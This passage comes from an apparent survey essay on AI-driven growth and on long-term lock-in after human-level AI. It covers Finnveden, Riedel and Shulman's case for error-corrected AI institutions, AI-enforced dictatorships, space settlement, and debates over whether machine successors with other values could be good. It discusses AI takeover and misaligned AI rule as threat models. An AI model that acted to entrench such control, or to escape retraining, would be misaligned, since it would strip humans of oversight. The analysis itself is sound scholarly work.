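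Each of the arguments for fast growth also has a more direct test. For research, AI companies could give a newer model to randomly chosen teams, keep everyone's computing power the same, and measure how much more those teams discover. Repeated gains well above 15% per index point would support the argument. For capital, the test is how long an automated industry takes, without human workers, to produce equipment worth as much as its own. If it takes ten years, this process alone can support growth of only about 7% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require it to take less than three years.

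Evidence on wages is easier to misread. If firms hire fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, machines may be replacing them, but firms may also be cutting back after hiring too many, and the young people may find equally good jobs elsewhere. The pay of workers whom machines can't yet replace, such as electricians and nurses, would be more informative. If it rises as AI spreads, machines are still making human work more valuable. If it falls because former office workers are competing for those jobs, the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe may have begun, though it would take several more years to tell whether wages would recover.

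## How long an early distribution of power or values would last

If machines did all paid work, their owners might become very rich and powerful. This would matter little in the long run if the owners' heirs lost the advantage within a few centuries. A dictatorship established with the help of AI would also matter little if it fell within that time, as would the goals that developers give to the first human-level AI systems if other goals replaced them.

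A common objection to worrying about an early distribution of power or values is that its effects will "wash out" as later events pile up, until the world looks much as it would have anyway. People who raise this objection often make an exception for extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill tries to answer it. He accepts that an answer must point to effects that are contingent, very persistent and predictably good or bad, which are much the same conditions as Garfinkel set.

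The philosopher Christian Tarsney stresses in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that a change makes a permanent difference only if the alternative would also have lasted. For example, a ban on torture makes a permanent difference only if the country would otherwise have kept allowing torture.

Tarsney also thinks a lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle than a lack of power. Someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders and include enough correct predictions to convince them to follow it. People today might similarly have the power to make a permanent improvement without knowing which action would achieve it.

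### Small yearly risks over long periods

Suppose there is a fixed chance, h, that something overturns an arrangement in any given year. Then

chance of lasting t years = (1 − h)^t

If an early distribution of power or values has a constant 1% chance of ending each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the annual chance is 0.001%, it has about a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting a million. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual chance of ending must be no more than about one in 1.4 million.

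When yearly risks from separate causes are small, the total risk is roughly their sum. A regime might have a 1% yearly chance of falling, made up of 0.4% from succession struggles, 0.3% from foreign enemies, 0.2% from new technology and 0.1% from rulers who decide to give up power. If AI eliminated the first three causes, the regime would still face the remaining 0.1% yearly risk, so it would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. Anyone who expects a regime to last for millions of years therefore has to explain how it would avoid nearly every cause of change, including the rare ones.

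### What has lasted so far

Economists once expected family advantages to fade quickly. Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes wrote in 1986 that nearly all the earnings advantages of ancestors are "wiped out in three generations" (quoted in ProMarket). *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) tested this over almost six centuries. It used surnames to connect households in the Republic of Florence's 1427 tax survey with people who paid tax in Florence in 2011, and compared the average outcomes for each surname.

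Barone and Mocetti found that some of the advantage had survived. People whose surnames put their ancestors at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5% more today than people whose ancestors were at the 10th percentile. The same comparison for wealth in 1427 shows a difference of about 12% in real wealth today, which they estimated from people's income from property. People were also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, goldsmiths, or doctors and pharmacists if more of their supposed ancestors had been in the same profession.

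A shared surname doesn't prove descent, and the earnings for 1427 are estimates based on occupation and skill. The results held when Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare surnames and to surnames particular to Florence, which are more reliable signs of a family connection. But Florence may be unusual, and they say they can't generalise from it, according to The Week's *Florence has had the same wealthiest families for 600 years*. Gregory Clark has used surnames to argue that status also persists for centuries in England and Sweden, but critics reply that distinctive surnames mostly show how slowly whole groups converge.

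It is surprising that any trace of the Florentine advantage survived, but the advantage still fades. The elasticity of today's earnings with respect to ancestors' earnings is about 0.04, so doubling an ancestor's earnings goes with about 3% higher earnings today. If each of 20 generations passed down the same fraction of the advantage, that fraction would be about 0.85, since 0.85^20 is roughly 0.04. With a fraction of 0.5, almost nothing would be left. Even at 0.85, another six centuries would reduce the elasticity to about 0.0016, and after 10,000 years it would be undetectable.

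Political arrangements have often ended more abruptly. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Within a year of her death in 1558, her half-sister Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. Hitler purged his rivals in 1934, but his regime fell 11 years later when Germany lost the Second World War. New weapons have also ended long periods of security. No attacker took the land walls of Constantinople by storm for about 1,000 years, until an Ottoman army brought large cannon in 1453.

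Some political choices have lasted for centuries. The American constitution has preserved recognisable versions of its drafters' values for over 200 years. MacAskill also describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. It has not returned, although the Church later lost its religious monopoly over western Europe. It may be easier to destroy a set of beliefs permanently than to maintain one, because maintaining it requires each new generation to accept it.

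MacAskill doesn't think this record settles what will happen after human-level AI. A long period of instability can still end in a lasting state, as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably before settling in one slot. Past rulers died, could not choose what their successors valued, and faced rivals with new weapons. If AI removed these sources of change, the rate at which old regimes fell would be a poor guide to how long new ones would last. The record is better evidence of what rulers want. They have repeatedly tried to make their power or beliefs permanent, so some would probably try again with better tools. Many of those attempts failed for reasons the rulers did not foresee. This is harder to dismiss than the rate at which regimes fell, because better tools may bring new ways to fail.

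### Copying goals without error

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case that such tools are possible. They argue that human-level AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not predict that anyone will build one. For their argument to hold, an institution must be able to record its goals exactly, keep acting on them and protect itself from outsiders.

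People have always lost information when passing on their values. Writing helped, but readers can't learn from a written constitution what its drafters would have thought about a case they never imagined. Computers could store a whole mind that could answer such questions, which might be a simulation of a particular person's brain or a newly designed AI system that makes consistent judgments about new situations. Its goal could be to make decisions democratically, enforce a ban on certain weapons, revere one religion, or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

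Digital copies can last because a computer can correct damage before it accumulates. To use invented figures, suppose an institution keeps nine copies of a mind, each consisting of ten trillion bits. Every day the copies are compared, and any bit that differs is reset to the value that most copies have. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, an error survives only when at least five of the nine copies of the same bit change on the same day. The chance of that is about

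126 × (10^−6)^5 ≈ 10^−28

Here 126 is the number of ways to choose five copies out of nine. The chance that any of the ten trillion bits is wrong after a million years is about one in two million. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and worn-out hardware keeps being replaced. Finnveden and colleagues would store copies in many places so that no local accident could destroy them all.

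Even a perfect record would not be enough if the AI systems acting on it changed. An AI system has to learn about the world to do its job, and this learning could change its values if they are mixed up with its other knowledge, as they seem to be in people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original system for each important decision and tell it only what it needed to know. The institution could also brief several copies in different ways, let them debate, and follow the majority. It could reset systems with routine jobs to a tested state at regular intervals. MacAskill compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who could say directly what they had meant.

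All this requires people to learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues expect that the problem can be solved with enough time and effort. They note that people could test an AI system in thousands of simulated emergencies and perhaps read its thoughts, which is impossible with a human official. They think that if developers keep building more capable systems without a solution, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to the ordinary rise and fall of governments.

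Voting among copies protects against random errors but not against a mistake that every copy makes. In the worked example, nine copies with the same flaw would protect the goal no better than one. In a comment on the essay's summary, Wei Dai imagined a civilisation whose permanent goal is to create as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design of mind that seems to produce twice as much pleasure for the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing, so they all accept it and the civilisation starts producing something other than pleasure.

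Finnveden broadly agreed, and answered that civilisations could make their thinking more reliable, for instance by repeating it under different conditions and having many people and AI systems review the arguments. An extremely cautious institution could instead forbid any reasoning that might change its values. It could even stop all technological progress, but if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

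### Outside threats

An institution that stayed loyal to its goals could still lose a war. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume it starts with military and economic power that nobody can challenge. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber people and disloyal machines, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution or leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

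Natural disasters would be less of a threat to an institution run by machines. The main way an asteroid or a volcano could endanger civilisation everywhere is by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for a few years, and machines with another source of energy could wait for the dust to clear. Finnveden and colleagues list only a few things that could still end such an institution, including more powerful aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and some event that disrupts the whole universe.

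This is a persuasive argument that a dominant institution could last a very long time, but most of the difficulty is in becoming dominant. MacAskill suggests that a temporary hold on power might be enough to start with. A world government that could secure itself for ten years might use that time to find a way to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

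How long a government lasts depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 20% in the first period and halves in each period after that, the government has about a 65% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 20% per period, but the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, it has about a 2% chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. With a constant risk of about 2.2% a year, which is equivalent to 20% over ten years, it would have almost no chance of lasting even 1,000 years.

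### Rulers who don't die and successors who agree

Death has probably limited the power of individuals more than anything else. Less than three years after Stalin died, his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him at a Communist Party congress. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had copied his mind into a computer, or trained an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with these copies. Nobody inside the regime would have had a reason to change it. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a ruler in power, and would give selfish rulers a stronger motive to make their rule last, because they would live to enjoy it.

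A ruler who died could still choose successors more exactly than any monarch has. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with designed preferences. A dictator could design citizens who sincerely approved of the dictatorship, and would then not need to watch or frighten them. Even a free society might make its opinions permanent in this way. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works similarly, people who design their descendants to share their own moral views could end it.

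People might also alter themselves. A religious believer could choose to become so certain of their faith that no evidence could shake it, and a loyal party member could make their loyalty permanent to prove it was real. Someone who chose to want to obey a particular teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would never have a reason to undo the change.

If there is a limit to what can be invented, new inventions would eventually stop disrupting these arrangements. MacAskill expects a civilisation that had made nearly every possible discovery to face few surprises from technology, and its rulers would have AI advisers to help them avoid mistakes. It is much less clear that a regime would survive the transition, because decades of very rapid invention would produce many new weapons, ideologies and ways of making money, any of which could bring it down before it became secure. MacAskill thinks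 leaders would respond to these dangers with measures such as widespread surveillance, which would also help them keep power.

He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. An event can reduce this variance without fixing anything in place. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, the long-run result could depend on which country it was, even if that country's system of government changed many times afterwards.

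### Settling space

MacAskill thinks star systems might be so much easier to defend than to attack that whoever settled one could keep it indefinitely, unlike territory on Earth, which neighbours could attack again whenever they had better weapons. The original owners could still sell or give away their star systems, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one. Settlement might begin soon after human-level AI, because sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably need only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

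Nobody knows whether star systems would be this easy to defend. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. Attackers might also find a way to attack across light years, and a settler could be sure of keeping a system only once technology had stopped improving.

Being first to leave may not mean being first to arrive. If an early ship travels at speed v and a later one at a higher speed w, both measured as fractions of the speed of light, the later ship can overtake the earlier one if it leaves within

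distance × (1/v − 1/w)

years, where the distance is in light years. Tarsney uses 10% of the speed of light as a fairly cautious estimate for settling space and cites an argument that more than 90% is achievable. For a star 1,000 light years away, a ship at 90% could leave almost 8,900 years after a ship at 10% and still get there first. If the early ship already travels at 90%, a rival at 99% has to leave within about 101 years. Overtaking is therefore a serious objection to claims based on slow early ships, but a much weaker one if nobody leaves until ships are nearly as fast as physics allows. It also requires a rival who is still free to launch. A government that controlled the whole solar system would own both ships.

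Distance would also make an empire hard to control. The far edge of the galaxy is at least 130,000 light years from Earth, so an order would take at least that many years to arrive, and a settlement that stopped obeying would be beyond anyone's control for a very long time. If an empire had a million settlements, and each had a 99% chance of keeping its original goals for 1,000 years, about 10,000 would have changed their goals by then.

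How much this drift matters depends on whether settlements can conquer one another. If they can't, 99% of the empire would still have the original goals after 1,000 years, but the proportion would keep falling unless the settlements prevented further drift. If they can, one settlement that came to value expansion above all else might take over its neighbours. Wide settlement makes it harder for any accident to wipe out a set of values everywhere, but it also makes it harder to keep everyone to the same values. An empire whose settlements all ran identical, regularly checked AI systems would drift less than one whose settlements were run by people.

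### Wealth, political power and machine values

Of the three, wealth seems the least likely to last by itself. Owners depend on someone to enforce their property rights, so most fortunes can't outlast the political order that protects them. Rapid technical change can also make an owner's machines worthless, and owners who change their minds can give everything away. The permanent shares in Christiano's model of capital are more plausible for an owner who holds a star system that nobody can attack, because that owner would not need a government's protection. Overtaking mainly threatens owners of this kind, because their claim depends on arriving first.

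Political power is better protected, because those who hold it command the force needed to remove them. Its main weakness is that rivals remain. Finnveden and colleagues' argument for stability assumes either a single dominant power or an agreement among most of the world's powers, and a world of several competing states meets neither condition. A state that froze its laws and goals could lose to one that kept adapting. Finnveden and colleagues mention the possible reply that AI systems might be equally good at war and business whatever their final goals, so a state could update its methods without changing its goals.

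MacAskill adds that rival countries might choose a permanent arrangement. They could sign a treaty and design all their military and police AI to enforce it, which would let them avoid the losses of a war. They would need to be able to inspect each other's systems and confirm that none had secret instructions. If inspection worked, the treaty could outlast the governments that signed it.

Rulers may also change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues accept that few people might want to build an institution whose goals they could never revise, and that most people might reach similar conclusions about what is good if they thought for long enough. If so, it would matter much less who held power at the start. MacAskill agrees that a dictator might later give up power or think carefully about their values. But he considers this less likely than in an open society, because nobody could make a dictator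 listen to opposing arguments. He also thinks people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

Machines' goals could last longest of all because they are the easiest to copy exactly. Machines need no heirs, and the same goals can guide every machine in a company, an army or a fleet of spacecraft. But the goals are easy to change while people can retrain the machines. A developer's choice of goals may last only until somebody trains a replacement, unless the earlier system helps design the later one. The goals become hard to reverse only when people can no longer retrain the machines or decide never to. After that, the most serious danger to those goals may be the kind of shared mistake in reasoning that Wei Dai described.

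### The effect of uncertainty on long-run value

Tarsney offers a way to include these doubts in a calculation. He compares two uses of $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries adds about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing existential catastrophe raises the chance that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years by a tiny amount, p. He counts only the value after those 1,000 years.

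An improvement stops mattering once some later event would have produced the same situation with or without it. For survival, this could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway, or the arrival of a new civilisation that would have replaced a lost one. Let r be the average number of such events per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so future value shrinks as if Tarsney had applied a discount rate of r. If people stay on Earth and each year of civilisation is worth v, the total is roughly

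expected value = p × v / r

provided that the Earth stays habitable for much longer than 1/r years. A tenfold fall in r makes the improvement ten times as valuable, because it lasts ten times as long on average.

If people settle space at a steady speed, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, until they run out of nearby stars. If an early improvement fades at a constant rate r, adding up t³ × e^(−rt) over all future time gives 6/r⁴, so a tenfold fall in r can make the improvement 10,000 times as valuable. Most of the benefit then comes from late periods when civilisation is very large, which only a lasting improvement can affect.

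Tarsney deliberately chose figures unfavourable to the long-run programme. He assumed that devoting all human labour to the problem for 1,000 years would raise humanity's chance of survival by only one percentage point. On that basis, $1 million raises the chance by two parts in 100 trillion, and the long-run programme does more good than the health programme only if r is below about one in 7,400 a year with space settlement, or one in 83 million without it. But if $1 million instead reduced the risk by one part in ten billion, and life in the solar system became 100 times as valuable as it is now, the long-run programme would do more good even without space settlement whenever r was below about 0.6% a year.

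Nobody knows the true value of r, and it would be a mistake to replace that uncertainty with an average rate. Suppose someone on an Earth-bound future thinks a reform has a 90% chance of facing a yearly risk of 1%, a 9% chance of facing 0.01%, and a 1% chance of facing 0.0001%. In these cases it lasts an average of 100 years, 10,000 years and a million years. Its expected duration is

0.9 × 100 + 0.09 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years

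The average yearly risk that a reform will be undone is about 0.9%, which would suggest that it lasts only 111 years. This risk reduces the reform's value, but uncertainty about the risk raises it again, because most of the value comes from the unlikely case in which the reform lasts. The same uncertainty means that an arrangement that has already survived for 1,000 years is more likely to be one of the stable ones.

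Tarsney finds that the long-run programme can be worth more than the health programme even if the conditions that favour it are unlikely. Given a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle space, and then a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million, it is worth at least 47 times as much, even with his pessimistic estimate of p. He is uneasy because this result may depend on tiny chances of enormous rewards, and he knows of no agreed way to decide when a chance is too small to count. He suggests that people should perhaps plan for thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

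He also suspects that r is higher for reforming institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later generations could more easily undo such reforms or carry them out themselves. In his figures for a civilisation that settles space, lowering r from one in 10,000 to one in a million makes an intervention about 14 million times as valuable. Someone who assigned the higher rate to a dictatorship and the lower rate to an AI takeover would therefore rank the takeover as far more important, even if the dictatorship were much more likely and did more harm per year. If the methods of preserving goals that Finnveden and colleagues describe worked equally well for a dictator, the two rates would be about the same, and the ranking would again depend on how likely each outcome was and how much harm it did.

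## How much depends on whose values prevail

The importance of a lasting change depends on how much the possible outcomes differ in value. A distribution of power could last for millions of years and still hardly matter if everyone who might have ended up in charge would have built an equally good world, but it would matter enormously if some would have built wonderful worlds and others worthless ones.

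### Near-best or near-worthless futures

Bostrom wrote that existential risk is most useful as a concept if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this idea Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can produce a future in between. If Dichotomy is true, people can improve the long-run future only by making the good kind more likely, as Bostrom's maxipok rule recommends.

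A permanent dictator seems an obvious counterexample to Dichotomy, since a dictator could make the world as good as possible, as bad as possible or anything in between. Someone who believes Dichotomy has to explain why the worlds in between are so unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi examine three explanations and conclude that none of them supports Dichotomy.

Whose values prevail would matter less if societies converged on good values. Bostrom suggested that many civilisations that are good enough to begin with would gradually approach the best possible course. A civilisation that achieved 1% of the possible value would then go on to achieve, say, 90%. But a dictator might discover what is right and not care, or might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even free people might never work out what is right, or might prefer their own interests. Competition could also push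 all societies in the same direction, but MacAskill and Assadi expect future people to understand such pressures well enough to cooperate against them.

One reader of the paper offered a better argument for convergence. People who want to do whatever is right, without having decided what that is, can pool their evidence and should come to similar conclusions. Sharing evidence wouldn't lead someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows to agree, because no fact about the world would show that either was mistaken. So convergence depends on how many people want to do whatever is right.

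Another explanation is that value has an upper limit:

value of the future = f(total wellbeing)

On this view, the value of a world always rises with wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world of a hundred billion free and very happy people, with no war and hardly any suffering. Their intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify trading this world for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If so, the world they imagine may already be near the ceiling, and so may many others.

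This supports Dichotomy only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it but high enough that today's world hasn't already done so. The result also depends on what exists elsewhere. If the universe contains enormous numbers of aliens, humanity can add only a little to the total. The curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so someone who believes in a ceiling should act much like someone who doesn't.

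Bad futures are a bigger problem for this explanation. Ten solar systems full of beings in agony seem about ten times as bad as one, so badness doesn't appear to have a limit. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. If happiness in one of them nearly reaches the limit on goodness, while suffering adds up across all of them, even a 1 in 10^22 chance of the worst case would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. That would be a reason to welcome extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends. One reader replied that beings in such misery would end their lives, and that this future is therefore very unlikely unless somebody creates suffering as a threat. But digital minds might have no control over whether they keep running.

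The remaining explanation is that the best uses of resources are far more valuable than all others. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use, whatever it is, "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is a thousand times better than nearly everything else people are likely to make, any future not devoted to it is close to worthless by comparison.

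The evidence for such a large gap is mixed. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic attacks. But sensations such as brightness usually grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus.

MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times better than the best they have known should choose the three days. MacAskill and Assadi find the ten good years at least as attractive, but they admit that this may be a failure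 of imagination. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so selection pressure was stronger for extreme pain than for extreme joy. Other kinds of minds might be capable of much greater happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about valorium.

### Futures divided among several groups

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the universe. If the groups devoted to valorium hold 30% of all resources, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi think people could change these shares before anyone settles space, for instance by spreading better moral views.

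With an 80% chance of survival, raising that 30% share by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 of the best possible value, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003.

One reader thought that division could support Dichotomy instead. If a million groups each held a small part of the universe, their differences would average out, and all surviving futures would be worth about the same. This is a good reason not to spend much effort on any one group, but a weaker objection to changing something that affects all of them, such as widely held moral beliefs or the rules for dividing resources.

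MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who gives some weight to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of values should expect a mixture of the two, which includes futures of intermediate value. One could reply that the valorium case should dominate the calculation because much more is at stake if valorium exists. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to the idea that the best use is a hundred thousand times better than the rest, and then ten billion times better, with no limit to the expected value.

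The most important objection is that MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stricter claim than defenders of maxipok need. Maxipok is a rule of thumb, and it can be useful even if it sometimes fails. One critic suggested a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lasting changes for the worse leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Such changes would be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. The critic accepted that a universe divided between good and bad groups is an exception.

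If this weaker version is true, the two sides disagree much less about what to do. Both would try to prevent a permanent dictatorship, and they would differ mainly over smaller improvements, such as a slightly fairer division of space. Another reader pointed out that rival governments would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should guide it.

### A surviving future worth a tenth of the best

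If Dichotomy is false, improving a surviving world could matter more than making survival more likely. MacAskill illustrates this in "Better Futures" with numbers close to his own views. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and if it does, the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. The loss from poor quality is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times the loss from failing to survive, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

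For other numbers, let S be the chance of survival and F the value of a surviving future as a share of the best. Then

loss from poor quality / loss from non-survival = S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

With MacAskill's numbers, the ratio is 4 × 9, or 36. If S stays at 80% but F is 90%, the ratio falls to 0.44, and non-survival becomes the larger loss. If S and F are both 10%, the two losses are equal. If S is 99% and F is 1%, the ratio is 9,801.

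MacAskill cites surveys and forecasts to support a chance of survival above 80%. But "survival" here means avoiding AI takeover as well as extinction, so people who expect a takeover will put the chance much lower. People who think machines would do something worthwhile with the world may not count a takeover as a loss.

The quality figure is even harder to defend, partly because MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by comparing gambles. On their scale, a future worth 10% of the best is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who prefers an ordinary pleasant future to that gamble should rate the pleasant future above 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

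MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways in which a pleasant world could go badly wrong without anyone noticing. If pleasure is all that matters, a future full of friendship, art and discovery wastes resources that could have produced far more pleasure. But a future of machines in permanent bliss misses almost everything of value if friendship and knowledge also matter in themselves. A civilisation that never leaves the solar system might be nearly as good as one that fills the galaxy, or it might be worth less than a billionth as much. They think the suffering of farmed animals may already outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries, though most people don't see it as a catastrophe.

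These examples support being uncertain about F more than they support any particular estimate of it. They show that people who act on a mistaken moral theory could lose most of the available value, but not how likely people are to do so.

The ratio of 36 also compares complete solutions, and nobody has one for either problem. Raising the surviving future's value from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk to survival, but MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that such improvements are hard to make.

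### Many people with different values

Even if very few possible futures are great, reaching one might not be hard if people aim for it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) discuss whether people would aim for a great future and succeed. They give the example of aeroplanes, which are common because engineers try to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that nearly everyone will come to hold the right values. They find it more plausible that some people will, and that these people will get much of what they want by trading with everyone else.

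Such trades could give two groups nearly everything they want, even if each starts with only half of the resources. For example, two groups might each own 50 star systems near the Earth and 5,000 distant ones. The traditionalists care almost entirely about the nearby systems, while the expanders want as many happy minds as possible and don't care where they live. If the traditionalists swap all their distant systems for the expanders' nearby ones, the traditionalists get all 100 nearby systems, and the expanders get 10,000 of the 10,100 systems instead of 5,050.

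A small minority could fully achieve its goal if the goal is cheap. Most owners might use digital workers without caring whether the workers enjoyed their lives. If making all of these workers happy cost 0.5% of the world's resources, a group that owned 1% could pay for it and have half its wealth left.

Trade achieves much less when both groups want to use every resource for incompatible purposes. Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who knows that a group hates suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless the group meets their demands. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that threats could cancel or reverse the gains from trade. Groups would need a way to enforce agreements and punish extortion without letting the enforcer take everything.

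The minority could also be wealthier than it first appears, because very rich people may spend most of their extra wealth on moral aims. MacAskill and Assadi represent a person's preferences as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra dollar of selfish spending adds less than the one before, but each dollar of moral spending adds about the same. Suppose, for instance, that f(x) is the natural logarithm of x, and g(y) is y divided by a billion. Someone with this very weak moral preference spends everything on themselves until they have $1 billion. With $100 billion, they still spend only $1 billion on themselves and give the other 99% to moral aims.

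The argument fails for people whose selfish desires never run out, such as someone who wants to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. It also fails if many people want to be the richest, because they could spend without limit on outdoing each other. Moral aims can also be mistaken; for example, a believer might use a galaxy to build temples to a god who doesn't exist.

### A small group or one ruler

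The argument about wealth still applies to a single ruler, and in one way more strongly, because a ruler who already owns everything has no reason to spend more on being the richest. But nobody could correct the ruler's moral mistakes, and the ruler would have no one to trade with.

Suppose 10% of people would use vast wealth well, and the other 90% would produce nothing of value with it. If a million randomly chosen people own the universe, about 10% of its resources go to good uses. If one randomly chosen person owns it, there is a 10% chance that everything goes to good uses and a 90% chance that nothing does. Before any trade, the expected value is the same in both cases.

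Trade changes this comparison. Suppose that any owner with good aims can persuade the others to make their own projects much better in exchange for little. With one owner, the chance of a good outcome is still 10%. With ten randomly chosen owners, it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Most of the protection then comes from having several independent owners rather than one, and going from ten to a million adds less.

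This example probably makes a small group look better than it would be. People who seize power together tend to choose partners who agree with them, so ten plotters may have only one or two sets of values among them. A stronger member might also take what the others own instead of trading for it. And if cruel people are more likely to become dictators, as MacAskill suspects, the chance that a lone ruler has good aims would be below 10%.

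### Machine successors

Christiano's ranking puts machines with other values first, and that ranking depends on how bad a world run by such machines would be. In a 2018 essay, he called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an AI that does what people want is worth 1, a future under a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

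Christiano argued that a machine's welfare may matter morally even if the machine would do nothing worthwhile with the universe, a distinction people easily miss. He worried that companies would build AI systems that seem very sympathetic, and that people would then hand over the future out of kindness. Some people expect to be happy with whatever AI chooses to do because they think of it as humanity's child. He thought it would be just as accurate to compare AI to PepsiCo, his earlier example of a company run by machines purely for profit.

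In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argues that AI systems will be people's descendants, and that treating them as rivals is an evolutionary mistake. He counts anything that codes for behaviour as genes, including culture. He says people are now passing on laughter, friendship, law and democracy to AI, and that AI systems that help build better ones will tend to pass them on again. He compares opponents of AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave the Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber and attack those who stayed.

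Critics accused Hanson of stretching the word "descendant". In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he replies that he means it literally, since in the general theory of natural selection a descendant is anything that a similar, earlier thing helped to cause. By this definition even a novel can have descendants, though he thinks advanced AI would be especially worthy ones. A reader objected, rightly it seems, that this doesn't explain why anyone should care about AI descendants. Natural selection may explain why parents love their children, but people who choose not to have children aren't making a moral mistake.

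An exchange in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* shows what could go wrong when machines inherit only part of human culture. Katja worries that AI systems might just want to make profit, and Robin answers that people already want this. Katja replies that people mostly want profit for other things, such as being liked by other people. A machine might also inherit curiosity but no concern for anyone's experience, and fill a galaxy with research that nobody enjoys. People who think value is easily lost in this way doubt that a successor would be good unless its makers copied human values quite closely.

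Hanson expects human values to change as well. If people's values a million years from now will be as strange to us as a machine's, losing control to machines may matter less than it seems. But people who keep control can at least notice how their values are changing and try to guide the process.

Christiano argued that some machines would be good successors even if their values differed from ours. His example, which he called implausible, was a simulated planet on which intelligent life evolves. Its people might care about different things from us, but he saw no strong reason to think their civilisation would be worth much less than ours. The golden rule suggests that we should give them a chance if we would want powerful aliens to give us one. A good future may therefore not require successors that share our human origins, but AI companies don't build their systems by evolving them on simulated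 planets.

He guessed that finding a good successor could recover 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building an unaligned AI, though he thought more reflection might lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. He still preferred aligned AI, because people who keep control can decide later to hand it over, but may be unable to take it back once they have. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must remain recognisably human with people who hope for a "worthy successor" very different from us, and suggests that they might compromise. For example, humans could keep the Earth and nearby stars and leave distant galaxies to their successors.

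### Total welfare, suffering and moral truth

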